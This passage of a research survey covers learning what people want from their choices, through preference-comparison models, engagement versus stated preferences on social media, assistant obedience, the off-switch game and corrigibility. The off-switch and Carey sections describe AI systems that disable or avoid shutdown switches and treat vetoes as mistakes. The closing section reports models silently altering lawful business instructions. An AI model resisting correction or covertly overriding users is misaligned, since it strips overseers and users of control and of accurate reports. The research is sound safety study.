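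The robot only had to predict which cup the person would take, though. To infer her utility, it would also have to determine whether her caution was an error. Choosing the stable tower earns one point less on average, which is a mistake only if she is indifferent to risk; otherwise, it may be what she wants.

### What people judge when they compare

Comparisons raise a different problem, because a learner may misunderstand what people are comparing. Systems that learn from comparisons of short clips usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall. In the other, it scrapes a wall but narrowly avoids a crash. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the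 crash, but most people would probably prefer the second.

They propose that people judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. They call this shortfall the clip's regret. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a state onwards. The car that speeds towards the wall has high regret because V falls sharply by the end of the clip.

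In one study, people learned a game in which a delivery van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

| Assumption | Average prediction loss | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| People compare total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
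| People compare regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted the answers better, although neither model predicted them well. Its main benefit in this task was that the learner needed fewer comparisons to find good behaviour for the van. With small sets of comparisons, the regret model led to nearly optimal behaviour more often. With large sets, both models always led to nearly optimal behaviour, though the regret model's was usually slightly better.

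The choice of model can matter more when a task has no fixed length. Suppose each step costs the van 1 dollar until it arrives. If the learner adds 2 dollars to the reward for every step, the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so a model based on total reward predicts the same answers. But each step now earns 1 dollar, so the van does best by never arriving. The regret model predicts different answers for the two rewards, so the learner can use comparisons to distinguish them. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the correct optimal policies, which comparisons based on total reward do not guarantee.

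Many systems learn from real people's comparisons on the assumption that people compare total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that such systems may instead be learning how good each decision was and treating that as a reward.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the mismatch by changing how people answer instead of changing the model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It tests three methods: showing people each clip's total reward or regret, training them to judge by one or the other, and rewording the question. The first two brought people's answers close to whichever model the researchers had chosen. But showing people the reward or regret requires knowing the reward the learner is trying to find, so that method is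 only a proof of concept. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

Training is more practical, but it may not carry over to other tasks. In a follow-up experiment, people trained on one task had to apply the same standard to a new one. For one of the models, the training had no effect on the new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the procedure tired people out.

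The researchers in these robot and game experiments, like Ghosal and colleagues, told people what to aim for, so the results don't show whether a learner could infer goals that people choose themselves.

### Language models as users

Researchers have also started to separate preferences from errors in the choices of language models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that play games with a partner over several rounds. It separates the utility of an outcome from the value of an action, which also depends on how the partner may respond. Two language models with the same preferences may value an action differently if one expects the partner to cooperate and the other does not. A learner that ignored these expectations would wrongly infer that the models had different preferences.

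The language models are the users in these games, so the results do not show whether a language model that watched a person book flights would allow for her mistakes.

### When clicks stand in for utility

Online platforms infer what people want on a huge scale, mostly from what they click and how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what can go wrong even if a platform's only goal is to make its users happy.

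Their user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. She looks at one item after another, each worth v to her on average, and gives up something worth W each time, such as a few minutes of sleep. After each item, there is a probability q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. But each item also has a probability p of tempting her impulsive self, which moves on to the next one before her reflective self can stop. On average,

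session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she looks at after she has had enough. The table shows examples with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
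| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As tempting as she will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

In the second and third rows she looks at nine items, so the platform cannot tell from session length which kind of content it is offering. If it keeps making the content more tempting, sessions get longer until p reaches 0.83. Beyond that point her utility would be negative, so her reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, does not open it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the level of temptation that maximizes session length leaves her with a utility of exactly zero.

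Temptation is not always bad in this model. If more tempting items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p, her utility is highest when p is about 0.55. Sessions are longest when p is about 0.90, where her utility is still zero.

The model counts only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that no learner can avoid normative assumptions of this kind. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) extends the criticism to other systems that predict behaviour when their designers care about the preferences or judgements behind it. For example, an algorithm trained on radiologists' quick diagnoses may not learn the judgements they would reach on reflection.

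### A field test on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter (now X). The platform ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would, for example, reply, retweet or linger. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets this algorithm selected for each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

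Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm to the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the latest ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's selections also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted, and for political tweets it favored the ones they liked less.

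Milli and colleagues also ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own answers. This ranking contained less anger and hostility, but hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

The users were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and the study measured each timeline at a single moment. The users' answers are also an imperfect measure of utility, since people may say they want what they think they ought to want.

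### Quick choices, in the laboratory and on Facebook

The gap may exist partly because people click without thinking. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this with film recommendations. The researchers gave each recommendation a random name that suggested the recommender's race and gender, and measured how much people favoured recommenders from their own group. Some people had 15 minutes to choose four films, and others had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the unhurried choices and another on the rushed ones.

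| Advantage for the person's own group | Unhurried | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (981 people), chance of being chosen | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| First experiment, position in the algorithm's ranking | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Second experiment (753 white men), chance of being chosen | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Second experiment, position in the algorithm's ranking | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

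The first experiment supports the idea that hurry increases favouritism. In the second, people's own choices showed no significant favouritism in either condition, so the evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about algorithms. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, so a pattern that is faint in the data can be much clearer in its rankings.

The researchers then examined two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranked friends' posts and learned from quick reactions, while People You May Know suggested new friends and learned from decisions that users said they made more carefully. In the United States, 662 users rated the posts in their feeds. Among posts that a user wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. For friend suggestions, tested with 436 users, the researchers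 detected no favouritism and could rule out an effect of more than about 0.19 places. The pattern was similar for Hindus and Muslims among 200 users in India. News Feed favoured the user's own religious group by 1.11 places, and the friend suggestions showed no clear effect.

These field results fit the laboratory results, but they are weaker evidence about hurry because the two algorithms also differ in other ways and Facebook does not reveal how they work.

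Slower judgement doesn't always reduce favouritism. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, tweets from the other political side became less common. They suggest that people may favour their own side deliberately as well as automatically. If so, an assistant that treated all favouritism as a mistake would overrule something users want.

Agan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask a small sample of users what they value, find the kinds of content where their answers differ from their clicks, and correct its rankings for everyone. Without such answers, it could compare a quick behaviour, such as hovering over a post, with a slower one, such as writing a comment, and use the difference to estimate what users would choose if they took their time. They did not test either method. The first relies on people's answers being free of the bias in their clicks,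 and the second relies on that bias growing steadily as choices become quicker.

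## When to follow the user's choice and when the inferred utility

An assistant that overrules its user assumes that its estimate of her utility is a better guide than her own judgement. Suppose a direct flight costs 75 dollars more than the slow one and saves 3 hours. If an hour is worth 30 dollars to her, the direct flight leaves her 15 dollars better off. An assistant that estimates an hour is worth 18 dollars to her values the saving at 54 dollars, so it rejects the direct flight and leaves her 15 dollars worse off. If an hour is instead worth 18 dollars to her and the assistant estimates 30, it books the direct flight and leaves her 21 dollars worse off.

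Suppose she orders the slow flight and the assistant suspects that she is making a mistake. If an hour is worth either 30 or 18 dollars to her, overruling her is better for her on average when the probability of 30 is above 58%. But her order is evidence about which value is correct. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 0.05 per dollar, she would order the slow flight 32% of the time if an hour were worth 30 dollars and 74% of the time if it were worth 18. An assistant that gave the higher value a probability of 75% before the order should lower it to 57% afterward, and so should obey. It should overrule her only if it started above 76%.

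That calculation assumes that her errors are random. If she always overlooks part of the time saved, her order may tell the assistant nothing.

### What an assistant can gain by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares an assistant that always obeys with one that infers the user's utility from her orders and acts on the estimate. In each round, the user orders an action, and the assistant either carries it out or does something else. The autonomy advantage is how much more utility the user gets, on average, from the second assistant than from the first.

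This advantage is never negative if the assistant has the right model of the user and acts on the average of its posterior distribution. Obeying is one of the policies it could follow, so the policy with the highest expected utility cannot do worse. If the user never errs, her latest order is optimal under every utility that remains possible. It is therefore also optimal under their average, so the assistant always obeys. If she does err, an assistant whose estimate converges to the truth eventually obeys only her optimal orders.

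A traveller with w = 30 and β = 0.05 orders the direct flight 68% of the time. An assistant that knows w can save her an average of 4.81 dollars per booking compared with one that always follows her orders. At β = 0.01 it could save her 6.94 dollars, but her orders would then be weaker evidence about w. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where the assistant eventually gained more from less rational users but took longer to do so.

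An assistant with a wrong model of the user can do worse than one that simply obeys. If it is certain that w is 18, it never books the direct flight, and the traveller ends up 10.19 dollars worse off per booking than with an obedient assistant. In the simulations, users chose among ten actions with ten features. The assistant disobeyed too often when its model left out features that mattered to the user, and could then do worse than blind obedience. Adding irrelevant features made it obey more than it needed to, but it still did better than blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model with more features.

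A wrong β did not harm an assistant that used the most likely weights, because the error only rescaled those weights. But it could mislead an assistant that used the posterior average, because β determines how quickly the user's orders outweigh the prior.

Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. If some set of weights makes an order the best option, it will nearly always be the best option under an estimate fitted to that order alone. The assistant obeys for a trial period, fits a separate estimate to each order, and calculates the share of orders that are the best option under their own estimates. If the share is not close to one, the model is probably missing features, and the assistant keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, an assistant that used this check did better than an unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

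How much the check detects depends on the choices available. If the traveller orders a flight that leaves at ten instead of one that leaves at five because she prefers the later departure, even though it is slower and more expensive, no positive value of time can explain her choice, and the check counts it as a failure. But if she only ever decides whether to pay for a faster flight, some value of w explains each order on its own. The assistant then passes the check however much she dislikes early departures, and even if she always ignores layovers.

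### The off-switch game

An assistant can also announce its plan and let the user veto it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot with three options: act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Let U be the value of the action to her, with zero for doing nothing, and let π(U) be the probability that she allows it. Acting at once is worth E[U] on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. The value of deferring is therefore

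Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A user who never errs allows an action exactly when it helps her. Waiting is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. That average is at least E[U] and at least 0, so Δ cannot be negative. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help her but might also harm her.

For the direct flight, U is 15 if an hour is worth 30 dollars and −21 if it is worth 18. The table gives Δ in dollars.

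| User's rationality | 60% sure that w = 30 | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 8.4 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| β = 0.05 | 3.3 | −2.8 | −4.6 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.5 | −5.1 | −6.8 |
| Chooses at random | −0.3 | −5.7 | −7.3 |

Deferring loses value as the user becomes less rational and as the assistant becomes surer that the flight is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². For any such distribution,

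E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)],

where π′ is the slope of π. Subtracting the larger of μ and 0 gives

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the user reverses the robot's best guess).

The first term is the value of the information in her decision, and the second is the utility that would be lost if the reversals were random. The first term is zero if the robot is certain (σ = 0) or if her decision does not depend on U. In the Boltzmann model, π′ equals βπ(1 − π), so the first term vanishes as β goes to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

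*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality and shows that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice.

Designers could make a robot defer more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also point out that the user's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

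### Errors in the assistant's own model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that uncertainty protects the user only if the assistant is uncertain about the right things. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing what it is. Suppose a programming error makes the booking assistant add extra fares to a flight's value instead of subtracting them. The direct flight now seems to be worth 3w + 75 dollars more than the slow one, which is positive for every possible value of time, w. The assistant is then certain that it should book the direct flight, however unsure it is about w, and it treats a veto as a mistake.

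In Carey's example, one system in ten has a sign error like this. A risky action is worth 2 to the person in half of cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. A faulty system calculates the −50 as 54, so it always takes the risky action. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The person can gain at most 2 in any case, so the average is negative whatever orders she gives. Adding an off switch does not help if the system decides for itself whether to comply.

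If engineers hard-code the system to stop on command, the average can rise to 0.9, because the person gets 1 from each working system and stops the faulty ones. But a faulty system will avoid the situations where the switch works if it can. A large reward for stopping makes the working systems stop too. Engineers could instead compensate the system for exactly what it expects to lose by stopping, but then it will avoid the switch for even a slight benefit.

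One reply, from Milli and colleagues, is that an assistant can test its model first. Carey's counterexample is a system that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly during the test, then carries out the bad action every time afterwards. Another reply is to make the assistant uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey argues that nobody can compute with such broad uncertainty, so designers would need approximations, which could contain their own errors. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) acknowledges that a system may still resist correction if its uncertainty is badly specified.

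Even a correct program can learn too little from what it observes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is optimal under two goals, an assistant that assumes the user chooses optimally may see the action and still be uncertain which goal is the true one.

Carey still thinks designers could make this kind of assistant safe to correct by adding a small shutdown module. The module would be simple enough for engineers to verify, it would work even when the rest of the program is wrong, and the assistant would have no incentive to remove it. This would be a good defence against disasters, but it would not help much with ordinary disagreements, because the assistant would still have to decide whether to book the 75-dollar flight when nobody has pressed the shutdown button.

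### Recommendations that hold up under several utilities

An assistant can also avoid relying on a single estimate. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) considers a ride-hailing platform that learns from drivers' past routes and suggests routes for new trips. Each driver picks the route that seems best given her imperfect impression of the road network. A suggested route should be good under the true costs, but it should also look good to the driver, or she will ignore it. Lin and colleagues therefore measure both an actual and a perceived suboptimality gap.

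A single estimate can do badly on both. In a simplified version of their example, a job needs 1 unit of material B, 100 units of material A, or a mixture, and each unit of either costs about 0.71. Most people use B, but a few think A is so cheap that they use 100 units of it. Both choices would be optimal if A cost a hundredth as much as B, so the learner infers those prices, which give every observed choice a suboptimality loss of zero. At those prices, every mixture that does the job costs the same, so the learner recommends one at random. At the true prices, this costs 35 more than the best choice on average.

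The conformal method has four steps:

1. The learner estimates the utility weights from part of the record.
2. For each remaining choice, it finds the weights closest in angle to the estimate that make the choice optimal.
3. It finds the smallest angle that covers a chosen share γ of these choices, with a small correction for sample size.
4. It recommends the option with the lowest worst-case cost over all weights within that angle.

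In the example, the set includes prices at which 100 units of A would be very expensive, so the method recommends 1 unit of B and the actual gap falls to zero.

If the choices come independently from a fixed distribution, then with probability at least γ the set contains weights that explain the next person's choice, though it may not contain the true weights. When the set always contains such weights, Lin and colleagues prove upper bounds on both gaps. The bound on the actual gap gets looser as people's average impression moves away from the true costs, so a shared bias weakens the guarantee.

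They tested the method on 1,000 simulated people and compared it with acting on a single estimate.

| Problem | Reduction in actual gap | Reduction in perceived gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the shortest route | 20–30% | 15–23% |
| Packing a knapsack | 40–57% | 14–20% |

The method had no advantage with only 160 observations for estimation and calibration combined. An assistant would need many bookings from one traveller, or would have to pool the choices of people who might want different things.

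The assistant would also have to define the worst case. Suppose w could be anywhere from 18 to 30 dollars. A trip's total cost, counting fare and time, is highest at w = 30. The direct flight is 15 dollars better there, so an assistant that minimizes the worst-case cost books it. One that minimizes the largest possible regret declines it, because booking could be a 21-dollar mistake and declining at most a 15-dollar one.

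### How current practice draws the line

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2026 version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wants models to serve what people value and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. When instructions don't cover a situation, it wants models to use judgement.

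*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and can raise these points with her. But it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has made. The same document asks models to support correction and shutdown.

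For the traveller who orders the slow flight, this means telling her that the direct one saves 3 hours door to door, then booking whichever she chooses. The off-switch table gives a reason to tell her first. At β = 0.05, an assistant that is 90% sure she would benefit does $2.80 better by booking at once than by asking. If hearing the facts made her choose perfectly, asking would be $2.10 better, provided the interruption cost her less than that.

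The case for following the inferred utility over the user's choice is strongest when more information would not fix her mistake. A person who gives in to temptation may know all the facts, and evidence from social media suggests that following people's clicks can give them content they say they do not want. An assistant that always defers has zero regret measured against the user's own choices, but it repeats all her mistakes. The argument for deferring is that she may know something the assistant's model leaves out, such as the five o'clock departure. An assistant with a wrong model may have no way to notice, and then her veto is her only protection.

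Models also differ in how far they follow instructions. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear, lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or changed 42.8% of them without telling the user, Claude Fable 5.2 did so with 29.7%, and the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, the model admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. These figures do not show whether the changes would have served the users better. But users cannot veto a change they do not know about, so the assistant loses the information that makes deferring worthwhile.
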